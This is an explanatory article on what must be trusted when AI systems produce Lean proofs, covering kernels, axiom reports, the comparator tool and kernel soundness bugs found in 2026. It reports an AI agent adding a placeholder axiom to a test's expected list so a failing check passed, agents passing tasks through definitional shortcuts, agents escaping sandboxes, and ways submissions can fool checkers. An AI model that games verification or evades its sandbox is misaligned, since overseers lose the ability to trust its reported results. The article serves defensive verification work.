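# What must still be trusted when AI produces machine-checked mathematical proofs

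## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software that mechanically checks mathematical proofs. People write both the statements and their proofs as code. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to its reference manual. Most AI-produced formal proofs are now written in Lean, and some are very long. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude and released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is too long for any human to digest.

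Anyone who receives a file like that has to rely on the software's verdict. The verdict is very strong on one narrow point, which a very small example can show.

### One theorem, from source code to kernel

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof. It comes, with the letters changed, from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the introductory textbook:

```
theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
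  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. `Prop` means "proposition", so `a` and `b` stand for any two propositions. The hypotheses `ha : a` and `hb : b` assume proofs of `a` and `b`. The conclusion comes after the last colon, and Lean parses it as "`a` and (`b` and `a`)". The whole statement means that if `a` holds and `b` holds, then `a` and `b` and `a` hold.

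The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. Lean keeps a list of goals, which are statements that still need a proof, and each tactic changes the list. At the start, the only goal is the conclusion. `apply And.intro` applies the rule that a proof of "X and Y" consists of a proof of X and a proof of Y, so it replaces the goal with two smaller ones, `a` and `b ∧ a`. `exact ha` closes the goal `a` with the hypothesis `ha`. The next `apply And.intro` splits `b ∧ a`, and the last two lines close the remaining goals.

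The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is acceptable, never sees these tactics. As they run, they assemble another object, the proof term, and Lean will print it on request:

```
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the sense that "whole number" and "text" are types of data in programming, and it treats a proof of the proposition as an item, or term, of that type. To prove an assertion, as the Lean textbook's chapter on propositions and proofs puts it, is to produce a term whose type is that assertion. For example, a proof that `a ∧ b ∧ a` follows from `a` and `b` is a function. Given the two propositions and a proof of each, it returns a pair containing a proof of `a` and a second pair, which contains a proof of `b` and a proof of `a`. Lean checks such a proof in the same way that many compilers check that a program never puts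 text where a number belongs.

The kernel checks that the outer pair proves `a ∧ (b ∧ a)`. Its left half must be a proof of `a`, and `ha` is one by hypothesis. Its right half must be a proof of `b ∧ a`, and the inner pair is one because it consists of `hb` and `ha`. The kernel therefore accepts the term. If the term had begun with `hb`, the kernel would have found a proof of `b` where a proof of `a` is required, and it would have rejected the whole term. The check doesn't depend on what `a` and `b` are about.

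Lean's elaborator runs the tactics in a source file and translates the terse notation people write into a fully explicit core language, which the kernel then checks. The elaborator is large and users can extend it, while the kernel is deliberately small. According to Lean's manual, the kernel is a type checker for the core language and leaves tasks such as working out omitted arguments to the elaborator. The standard kernel is written in C++, and there are independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself.

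An author can also type `sorry` where a proof should go. Lean turns the gap into an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and compiles the rest of the file with a warning. People planning a long proof routinely state the lemmas, put `sorry` under each, check that the main theorem would follow, and fill the gaps later. The warning appears only where the gap is. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs cautions that a theorem can carry the editor's blue check marks while a lemma it depends on ends in `sorry`.

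### Why nobody has to trust the search

The Lean textbook also gives a two-line tactic script for the theorem above, and the two scripts produce exactly the same term. The kernel therefore cannot distinguish between the scripts, or between a student, a brute-force search program and a language model as the author, and its check does not depend on either. *Trust*, a chapter of an online guide to Lean's kernel, says that tactics "do not need to be trusted at all". A tactic can be enormous and full of bugs, but it has to produce a term in the kernel's language, and the kernel rejects the term if the bugs make it invalid. The same is true of an AI system that writes Lean proofs.

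This division of labour depends on checking a proof being much easier than finding one. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that an algorithm can always decide whether a given formal text proves a given statement, but no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, N. G. de Bruijn compares the automatic theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but gets to choose the topics, and the checker to a student, who has the easier job but must work through whatever is assigned.

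*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, a total of 22,028,942 questions. Volunteers answered some by hand and many more with automated provers and their own scripts. Earlier open collaborations in mathematics had used human moderators to review contributions, but there were far too many to review here, so contributors had to submit their mathematics as Lean code that a machine could verify. By April 2025 the project had answered every question with a formal proof or refutation, and nobody had needed to judge whether any particular contributor or program was reliable.

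The claim in *Trust* covers only exported proofs, which are written out in the kernel's language so that a separate program can check them. This limit matters a good deal for AI-written proofs. Someone who skips the export and only compiles the file in Lean is also trusting the parser, the elaborator and everything else in Lean between the file and the kernel.

### The de Bruijn criterion

The design goes back to Automath, which de Bruijn conceived in 1966. *A Survey of the Project Automath* (de Bruijn, 1980) describes the aim as a language for writing entire mathematical theories so precisely that a machine could verify them by formal operations on the text, without regard to its meaning. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting tested the idea by translating a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into Automath without simplifying it, and the computers of the day were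 able to check the translation.

Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently of the tools that found them. They argue that even if a proof takes up megabytes, the program only has to check that each step follows one of a small number of logical rules, so the program can be short enough for a mathematician or logician to read.

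The criterion depends on the checker being small. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) reports J Moore's remark that, for a long time, anyone who wanted to believe everything the early prover nqthm had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program's code was longer. By contrast, the proof assistant HOL Light has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. Writing a Lean kernel takes more work. *What is the kernel?*, from the same online guide, calls it "not an afternoon project", though within reach of a determined amateur.

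*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two ways to build a trustworthy checker. The de Bruijn approach keeps the full low-level proof. The other approach comes from LCF, a 1970s prover whose design Isabelle inherited. In an LCF-style system, the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can create an object of type "theorem", so the system can discard each proof after checking it. I think this difference matters to someone who receives a proof from a stranger, because they can run a stored proof through a checker they choose themselves.

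### What a referee does that a kernel does not

Pollack imagines a reader who receives some computer files together with the claim that they prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In his account, a machine can check whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated formal system, but people must judge whether the derived formula expresses Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem they are comparing it with is stated in ordinary mathematics. To make that judgment, the reader doesn't need to read the proof, only the formal statement, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any assumptions.

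Ordinary refereeing mixes these jobs and relies on trust in other people. As de Bruijn observed, mathematicians believe a result partly because they know that others have checked it. This usually works, but Barendregt and Wiedijk recall Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, whose error went unnoticed for years, and the classification of the finite simple groups, some 10,000 pages that relied on "well-known" results, not all of them valid. Twelve specialist referees checked Andrew Wiles's corrected proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most mathematicians have accepted their judgement.

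Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that this social process is what makes a proof credible, and that people could only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agrees about the social process but rejects their conclusion. Many people can read a small checker, write others and run the same proof through all of them, so a community can build confidence in a formal proof much as it does in a printed one. He concedes that some of this confidence depends on physics, since the hardware has to behave as its designers expect. De Bruijn also saw no way to get an absolute guarantee, but he thought computers were better than people in every respect at this kind of mechanical verification.

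Pollack also holds that understanding a formal statement is no harder than understanding the theorem in a journal article. That seems right about the reading itself, but a referee also tests their understanding of the theorem while working through the argument, because a wrong definition tends to make the argument look odd. Nobody works through 17 million lines, so a proof of that length doesn't get this check. If the statement differs from the intended problem (a misformalization), the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it.

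### Mathlib

Unlike the example theorem, which needed only the word "and", a theorem about prime numbers or smooth surfaces needs many definitions. Lean users take most of them from Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers have built over about eight years. *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025) announced that Mathlib passed two million lines of code on October 28, 2025. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 770 contributors, 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. Software generated many of these theorems and definitions. Sixty people review new material, and 28 of them can accept it into the library.

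A proof that uses a Mathlib theorem cites it by name instead of copying its proof. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, this sharing makes a library of that size feasible. The kernel has to accept the cited theorems too, so a reader has little reason to worry about their proofs. However, the kernel can check only that a definition is well formed, not that it captures what mathematicians mean by the word. Mathlib relies on people for that. Reviewers read the definitions, and many people then use them and notice when something behaves strangely. Pollack hoped for libraries of this kind in 1997 for this reason.

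### Honest and malicious submissions

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The developers of Lean call a submission honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest file may contain mistakes, and even buggy tactics, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. They call a submission malicious if its code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious class.

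The claim that nobody has to trust the AI applies to the proof term that the kernel checks, but a Lean submission contains more than that. It is a program, and Lean runs parts of it while building the file. It can define new notation that changes the meaning of a familiar-looking statement, and it can run arbitrary code on the recipient's computer. The kernel can't protect the user if the submission has interfered with what reaches the kernel or with what the user sees afterwards.

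A proof can be classified as malicious even if the AI system that produced it had no bad intentions. A system that keeps trying until Lean reports success may find a loophole before it finds a proof, and the recipient cannot tell from the success message which it found. For any proof that might be malicious, Lean's developers recommend comparator, a tool that checks the submission in isolation against a statement fixed beforehand.

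### What is left to trust

The usual name for everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean is the trusted base. The de Bruijn criterion shrinks the part of it that consists of software. A reader still has to settle the following, and the order is a practical one, because a failure near the top can make the later checks worthless:

1. The way the check is run. The submitted code must have had no chance to tamper with the checker or its report.
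2. The kernel. It is a program, and a soundness bug could let it accept a proof of a false statement.
3. The axioms. The kernel takes them as given, and a single contradictory axiom is enough to prove that 1 = 0.
4. The formal statement and its definitions, including those from Mathlib. Somebody has to read them and decide what they mean.
5. The match with the open problem. A theorem can be true and clearly stated, and still be an easier variant of the famous question, or one that somebody answered decades ago.
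6. The choice of problem. De Bruijn hoped that mechanical checking would leave referees free to ask whether a paper is interesting and new, and no kernel can answer that for them.

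## Running the check on a proof from an untrusted source

Rute warned in *A better Lean checker* (2025), a proposal on the Lean community's forum, that the code in a Lean submission can run as soon as someone opens the file. The recipient should therefore decide how to check it before opening it. The Lean manual describes four levels of checking, ranging from a glance at the editor to comparator. Each level catches everything the one below it catches and more.

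### The check marks and the axiom report

Two blue check marks beside a theorem in the editor mean that the statement is well-formed and that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of it, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. A build can finish with a proof missing, because the placeholder `sorry` compiles with only a warning. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of real gaps in Lean projects, therefore also counts the placeholders that remain after an AI system has filled one in.

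This first level catches unfinished goals, failed tactics, accidental bugs in tactics and a `sorry` in the theorem itself. It misses a `sorry` in an earlier lemma and any axiom the author has added. This level is enough for people checking their own work as they write it.

The second level is the axiom report. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, directly or through the results it cites. For a complete proof, the list normally contains at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard in Lean. If `sorryAx` appears, there is a gap somewhere. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled code for some calculation, and any other name is an axiom that somebody added. For a proof from an honest colleague who uses libraries written in good faith, this report and a careful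 reading of the statement are usually enough.

The axiom report can still be wrong, though, because the command that produces it runs inside a Lean session that the submission's own code may have altered. The command can also omit axioms by accident. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which describes a Lean library for proving facts about blockchain programs, reports that this can happen when a theorem depends on axioms through certain imported definitions. The paper uses a custom program to search all 102,116 definitions, theorems and other declarations in the library. No axiom report can reveal a shortcut inside a definition, because the shortcut changes what the theorem means without changing its axioms. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by using such shortcuts.

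### The audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much difference the axiom report can make. They tested a tree search in which a language model proposes proof plans, writes complete Lean proofs for each plan, and spends more effort on the plans that look promising. In one test, they ran the search with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems stated in Lean. With 128 attempts per problem, the search appeared to solve 44. All 44 proofs compiled, and a scan for `sorry` found nothing.

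Vamshi and Yang then added the axiom command to every proof that had compiled and compiled it again. They rejected a proof only if the report listed `sorryAx`. This removed 19 of the 44 proofs and left 25.

The placeholders escaped the scan because of a bug in Lean's front end, the part that processes source files before the kernel checks the proof. Under certain conditions, one tactic could leave a gap without triggering the usual warning. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the bug affected Lean versions before 4.20.0, and at least three of the proofs DeepSeek originally published for its prover depended on it. Vamshi and Yang were using an affected version, 4.15.0.

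The tree search doesn't seem to have caused the false proofs. When the same model wrote 128 independent proofs per problem, the audit removed 8 of 18 apparent solutions, about the same share as with the tree search. But the false proofs distorted the comparisons people run such benchmarks to make. Raising the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of those solutions survived the audit. With the tree search, DeepSeek's model appeared to beat a rival, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, by 44 problems to 36, but it lost by 25 to 36 after the audit.

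The figure of 19 in 44 comes from a single run of one model on one benchmark, with a version of Lean that had a known bug, so it is not an estimate of how often AI systems in general produce false proofs. The same audit found no hidden placeholders in the successful proofs of the two other models, or on the three other benchmarks. But any model trained on a checker's verdicts will tend to repeat loopholes it finds.

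The prover must also be unable to change the axiom check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated part of a famous result in quantum complexity theory into Lean. An automatic test compared the axioms of key theorems with an expected list. During one repair session, an agent added the placeholder for missing proofs to the expected list so that the failing test would pass. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the missing lemma was then proved. The project recorded only one such incident, but a recipient who saw only the passing test could not have noticed it.

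### Replaying the stored proof

When Lean builds a project, it stores the finished theorems and proofs in compiled files. The third level of checking uses a program called lean4checker to run the contents of those files through the kernel again. With the option `--fresh`, it also rechecks the imported libraries. For *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper with Lean proofs, this kind of recheck started from an empty environment and covered 123,010 declarations.

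A replay catches theorems that got into the project without passing the kernel, either because of a bug in Lean's bookkeeping or because code in the submission added them. Lean's developers recommend it as a routine automatic test and as a deterrent to simple attacks.

Replaying the compiled files with lean4checker is too weak a check for a submission that may be malicious. Somebody has to build the project to produce those files, and the submission's code runs during the build. lean4checker also assumes that the compiled files have a valid structure, so a maliciously constructed file could attack the checker. If the theorem was never added to the files, the replay has nothing to reject, and Rute pointed out that lean4checker would have been insufficient in the DeepSeek case for this reason. He also showed that a submission can change the meaning of a familiar arithmetic symbol so that Lean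 displays a plainly false equation as a theorem. The build, the axiom report and the replay all accepted his example because the proof was valid for the altered meaning.

### How comparator works

These checks do not compare the submission with a statement that it cannot alter. Two volunteer tools already made that comparison. One was Rob Lewis's autograder for students' Lean homework, and the other was *SafeVerify*, by a developer known as GasStationManager. *SafeVerify* takes a compiled target file and a compiled submission, replays both, and checks that every theorem in the target appears unchanged in the submission and uses only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used it for some submissions. By default, however, it does not replay the submission's imports, so they must be trusted.

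Rute wanted an official tool, whose failures Lean's developers would treat as seriously as kernel bugs. Later in 2025 Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built comparator. According to *Comparator*, the tool's own documentation, its first purpose was to judge AI-written proofs in the AIMO mathematics competitions. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* now uses it to confirm its own verdicts. It works as follows:

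1. Somebody the recipient trusts writes a challenge file in a trusted environment. The file states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. A short configuration file names the theorems to check and the axioms that the solution may use.
2. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, where code can't read the user's home directory, can't use the network during the build, and can write only to the project's build folder.
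3. Still inside the sandbox, a separate program exports the result as plain data. Lean normally loads compiled files straight into memory and follows the pointers in them, which is risky with a file from an attacker. If such a file does take over the export program, the worst it can do is send comparator a bad export.
4. Comparator matches the theorem in the export against the challenge, along with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. It compares Lean's internal form of the statement, so changes of notation cannot hide anything.
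5. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that isn't on the permitted list. Hidden placeholders fail here.
6. It replays the whole proof, including the library results the proof uses, through Lean's kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, several other kernels must accept the proof too. This is worth doing, because Lean's release notes describe kernel bugs that affected comparator when it used the standard kernel alone.

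In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a forum thread about the design, Böving put the core logic at 176 lines, not counting the guard rails around it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds another layer of separation. This benchmark asks AI systems to prove or disprove open conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The AI system works in one isolated container, and comparator runs in another with a clean copy of Lean. Only the submission's source code passes between them, so an AI system gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib.

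The number theory paper suggests an easy way to test the set-up itself, which is to change the challenge file slightly and check that comparator rejects the proof. When the constant in the paper's challenge file was changed from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812, comparator rejected the proof.

A recipient without a challenge file can still run a related command, `lake check`. According to Lean's documentation, it builds the project in the same sandbox, replays the export and fails if it finds a non-standard axiom. It doesn't compare the theorem with anything, so the recipient must read the submission to work out what the theorem means.

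### What can still go wrong

The manual lists several assumptions that remain after comparator accepts a proof. Lean's logic must be consistent, comparator's code must be correct, the sandbox must be secure, and the kernels must not all share a bug. The statements in the challenge file must match what their author meant, and everything the file imports must be trustworthy.

The recipient must run the tool on a Linux machine from an ordinary user account, with no compiled files left over from earlier, and must trust the project's configuration files and the packages they bring in. The submission must also not exploit an unknown flaw in the machine's other software or hardware.

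The clean start is easy to get wrong. For *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000*, comparator reused files compiled earlier outside the sandbox. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee against a deliberately adversarial proof assumes a clean build, though the kernel checks remain valid. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev, who had worked on many Erdős problems with AI, said he had usually compiled parts of a solution long before it was finished. Rute replied that comparator would still be the best check available to him, and that the clean-start rule guarded against hacking that he thought current AI could not do.

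That was in December 2025, and it now looks too relaxed. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents in an internal security test had exploited a service accessible from their sandboxes to get onto the internet. Recipients can follow the rule more easily than authors can anyway, because they can copy the submission to a fresh machine and use comparator for the first build.

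### Who should write the challenge file

Typing a challenge file takes little time if Mathlib already has the right definitions. The number theory paper's challenge files import only Mathlib and then state the theorems. Problems for Lean's public leaderboard, which accepts a solution only if it passes comparator, are supposed to need perhaps a page of additional definitions. Most of the effort goes into making sure that the file means the right thing, which requires someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean well.

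Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 formal conjectures from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. They used AI to translate the other 18 problems into Lean, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, reviewed each translation. So an AI system can draft a challenge, as long as someone independent of the prover checks it.

The challenge file should not come from the prover, because comparator treats it as the standard of correctness. If the prover writes both the challenge and the solution, a match shows only that the two files agree. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), the AI system AxiomProver received three theorems in ordinary prose and wrote both the formal problem file and the formal solution. This is not evidence of a mistake, but running comparator on those two files could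 not reveal one in the problem file. In the 2025 design thread, Böving called generating challenges from an untrusted source "an easy trap for correctness".

Many proofs arrive without a challenge, and Rute suggested two ways to make one afterwards. The recipient can extract the statement and its definitions from the submission and read them closely, or restate the theorem independently and use the submitted proof to prove the new version. The second way seems safer, since a reader who starts from the submission's wording can easily overlook the same thing its author did. But it takes more work. Comparator requires an exact match, not just an equivalent statement, so somebody has to write a short proof that the submitted theorem implies the restated one. An AI system can write that proof, because the kernel will check it.

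Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need human attention even with a good challenge file. If the question is whether a conjecture is true, a submission may give the conjecture itself as the "answer" and trivially prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation calls for an additional check of every answer the solver supplies.

### Speed, and what "verified" means

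In October 2025, Böving timed comparator at 20 seconds on a single processor core for a proof of an Erdős problem, with Mathlib already compiled. That is fast enough for a final check but slow for training an AI system, which may need thousands of candidate proofs checked at a time. Companies therefore use faster but weaker checks. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker that Axiom Math runs as a public service. On 1,000 real requests, its median time was under a second, about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than comparator. It compares statements and rejects placeholders and non-standard axioms. However, it skips the replay, so it would miss a theorem that the submission's code had inserted without a kernel check.

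When a company announces that Lean has verified a proof, it may mean any of these levels of checking. The developers of the AI system Seed-Prover, for example, said in January 2026 that they had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. They had looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and non-standard axioms, and compared the final theorems with the original statements. Böving declined to give comparator a fast mode because he wanted "it passed" to have only one meaning.

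The recipient can avoid the ambiguity by running comparator again. If a proof takes too long to build on the recipient's machine, someone with more computing power can build and export it, and comparator will check that export against the recipient's challenge. The recipient doesn't have to trust whoever made the export, but the check covers only the exported proof, which may not match the published source code.

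## How far the kernel itself can be trusted

Every serious check of a Lean proof, including comparator's, ends with a kernel accepting or rejecting the proof. Kernels are programs and can have bugs. Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers fixed six flaws that could have made the official kernel accept a false statement. AI models helped find at least three of them.

### What a kernel has to get right

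A kernel mainly checks that every part of a proof term has the type its position requires. In the `sandwich` example this only meant comparing letters, but in most proofs the kernel also has to compute. A proof of `4 = 4` also proves `2 + 2 = 4`, because the kernel evaluates `2 + 2` and finds that the two statements agree. If a bug made the kernel treat 0 and 1 as the same number, a proof of `0 = 0` would also prove `0 = 1`.

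The kernel also has to restrict what data people can extract from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, which is convenient because mathematicians rarely care which proof they are using. But one proof that some number is greater than 2 might use 3, and another might use 5. If the kernel let people extract the number from each proof, two equal proofs would yield different numbers, and `3 = 5` would follow.

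Inductive types are more complicated. A user defines one by listing the ways to construct its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. The kernel generates an induction principle from this list. For natural numbers, the principle lets a user prove a statement about every number by proving it for zero and showing that it carries over from each number to the next. If the kernel left out the second requirement, anyone could prove that every number is zero. The kernel must also reject harmfully circular definitions, such as a type whose members contain functions that take members of the same type as input. Nested inductive types are harder still, because their definitions use the type itself inside another inductive type, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of smaller trees attached.

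For arithmetic, the official kernel stores whole numbers in binary and calculates with GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, because counting successors up to a million would be far too slow. Any error in GMP can therefore become an error in the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for August 21, GMP versions before 6.3.0 can give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The kernel now requires the newer version. By default, it also rejects numbers larger than 128 MB.

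HOL Light's kernel is much shorter than Lean's partly because it has no built-in inductive types or fast arithmetic. HOL Light builds both outside the kernel from simpler rules, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a false theorem.

### Why one false acceptance is enough

In Lean, `False` is a proposition with no proofs. It is an inductive type with an empty list of constructors, so its induction principle has no cases to check. Anyone who somehow obtains a proof of `False` can therefore prove any proposition `q` in one step:

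```
theorem anything (q : Prop) (h : False) : q :=
  False.elim h
```

A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept a proof of any statement, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. If an error in how the kernel handles an obscure data type leads to a contradiction, it is therefore as useful for faking proofs as an error about addition.

A soundness bug affects a theorem only if its proof, or something the proof depends on, uses the bug. Lean keeps its proofs, so people can check for this by running them through the repaired kernel. In late November 2026, after all of that summer's fixes, the official kernel still accepted an export of Mathlib.

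### The soundness bugs of July and August 2026

Two alternatives to Lean's official kernel are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. All three kernels turned out to have soundness bugs in the summer of 2026.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for July 22. Malicious code could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. This gave an attacker no new ability, because the code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already fake a proof in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator.

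The next bug did affect comparator, and it became public through a false disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published the "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson reported the "sensational news" that Lean and nanoda had both accepted the proof, and then that it was wrong. He added that people had found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

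The Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to the kernel's code for nested inductive types. Under certain conditions the kernel failed to check one of the arguments in a definition. Lean's front end does check that argument, so only code that sent the definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug. On July 28, when the false Collatz proof had been public for three days, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

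Nanoda did not have this bug, because it checked the argument that the official kernel missed. But the version that accepted Kumar's file was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and it was gone from the current version. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

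The August 21 release fixed four more flaws, including the GMP problem and one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt data that the kernel was using.

A third flaw was in the kernel's record of which terms it had already found to be equal. If it had matched `a` with `b` and `b` with `c`, it concluded that `a` matched `c`. That is sound mathematics, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal terms, so its result for the same pair of terms depended on what it had checked earlier. A carefully built definition could turn this inconsistency into a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the flaw with the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits.

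The fourth bug was in the test that decides whether something is a proposition. In some cases, a wrong answer made it possible to extract data from a proof, which would make 3 = 5 provable. The kernel's source code contained a second copy of the faulty test, which needed its own fix.

The table shows how the two alternative kernels fared with four of the flaws.

| Flaw in Lean's official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
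|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types (the Collatz bug) | Did not share it, but an older version had a separate bug | Shared it |
| Test for propositions | Shared it | Believed not to share it |
| Record of equal terms | Caught both exploits | Not reported |
| Memory counter | Not affected | Runs on the same Lean runtime |

Six fixes in a month is a lot for a component that exists to be trustworthy. But the number reflects a sudden increase in AI-assisted searching as well as the quality of the code, and the flaws were there before anyone looked for them. The August release also makes the kernel recheck the induction principles it generates, which were previously assumed to be correct.

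### Why a second kernel helps less against an adversary

Suppose that a faulty proof, written without any attempt to fool the checkers, has one chance in 1,000 of getting past a given kernel. If two kernels fail independently, its chance of getting past both is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is invented, but it illustrates why people recommend a second kernel. If two such kernels fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If the second kernel repeats one in ten of the first kernel's errors, the combined chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they were independent.

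The table gives some reason to expect shared errors. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel's. Nanoda has different authors and is written in a different programming language, but it still accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions.

An adversary changes the calculation much more than this. The kernels are public, so an attacker can download them, test millions of candidate proofs in private, and submit only one that works. An AI system in training can end up doing the same if accepted proofs earn it a reward. The risk then depends on how likely each kernel is to contain *some* bug that the attacker can find. If that probability is 30% and the kernels are fully independent, the chance that two are both vulnerable is 9%, and for three it is 2.7%. Getting below one in a million would take twelve kernels.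 Even 30% may be optimistic, since Kumar's file shows that both the official kernel and nanoda were vulnerable in early July.

The attacker still has to fit both bugs into one proof. According to Lean's release notes for July 28, the nested-type bug made this possible. The official kernel never checked the argument in question, so the attacker could fill it with something that the old nanoda would wrongly accept. Fooling two checkers is harder than fooling one, but in this case exploiting the first bug did not make the second any harder to exploit.

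A second kernel is still worth running. Kumar's file needed two separate bugs to pass, and it would have failed if its readers had used the latest nanoda. An attacker also has to commit to a particular file, while the recipient can check that file again later with kernels that have had more bugs fixed, so it is worth saving the exported proof and a record of which versions accepted it.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

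The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many kernels on the same collection of test proofs. In late November 2026 the collection contained 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and some corner cases that a kernel may either accept or reject. The site ranks kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A kernel may decline a test that uses features it does not support, and this does not count as an error.

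When Breitner (2026) posted his *Kernel Arena Update* in February, the arena had five checkers. By late November it had 36 entries, in languages including Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL and TeX. Fifteen, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another twelve accepted no invalid proofs but declined at least one. The other nine each accepted between one and six invalid proofs.

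The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check the whole of Mathlib, while the fastest entry takes 63 seconds. Running a second or third kernel therefore takes little processor time for most proofs. Lean4lean is slower than the official kernel. It also wrongly rejects seven valid tests, so a rejection from lean4lean alone needs investigation before anyone concludes that the proof is invalid.

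A perfect score means a kernel avoids the errors people have thought to test for. Some of the tests come from past bugs. One checks for the fault behind the Collatz "disproof", and nobody could have written that test before somebody found the bug. In November one experimental entry, metalean-fast, still failed it.

The arena's results also provide some evidence that kernels do not fail independently. Nine entries accepted invalid proofs, and their 29 wrong acceptances came from only 14 of the 97 invalid tests. Seven of the 14 fooled more than one entry, and one fooled six. An entry called nanoclo accepted two invalid proofs, and another called lazylean accepted both of those and one more. If their errors had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance of such an overlap would have been about 1 in 1,550. That pair was picked from many because its overlap is striking, and the tests concentrate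 on known difficult spots. Even so, programmers evidently tend to make mistakes in the same places.

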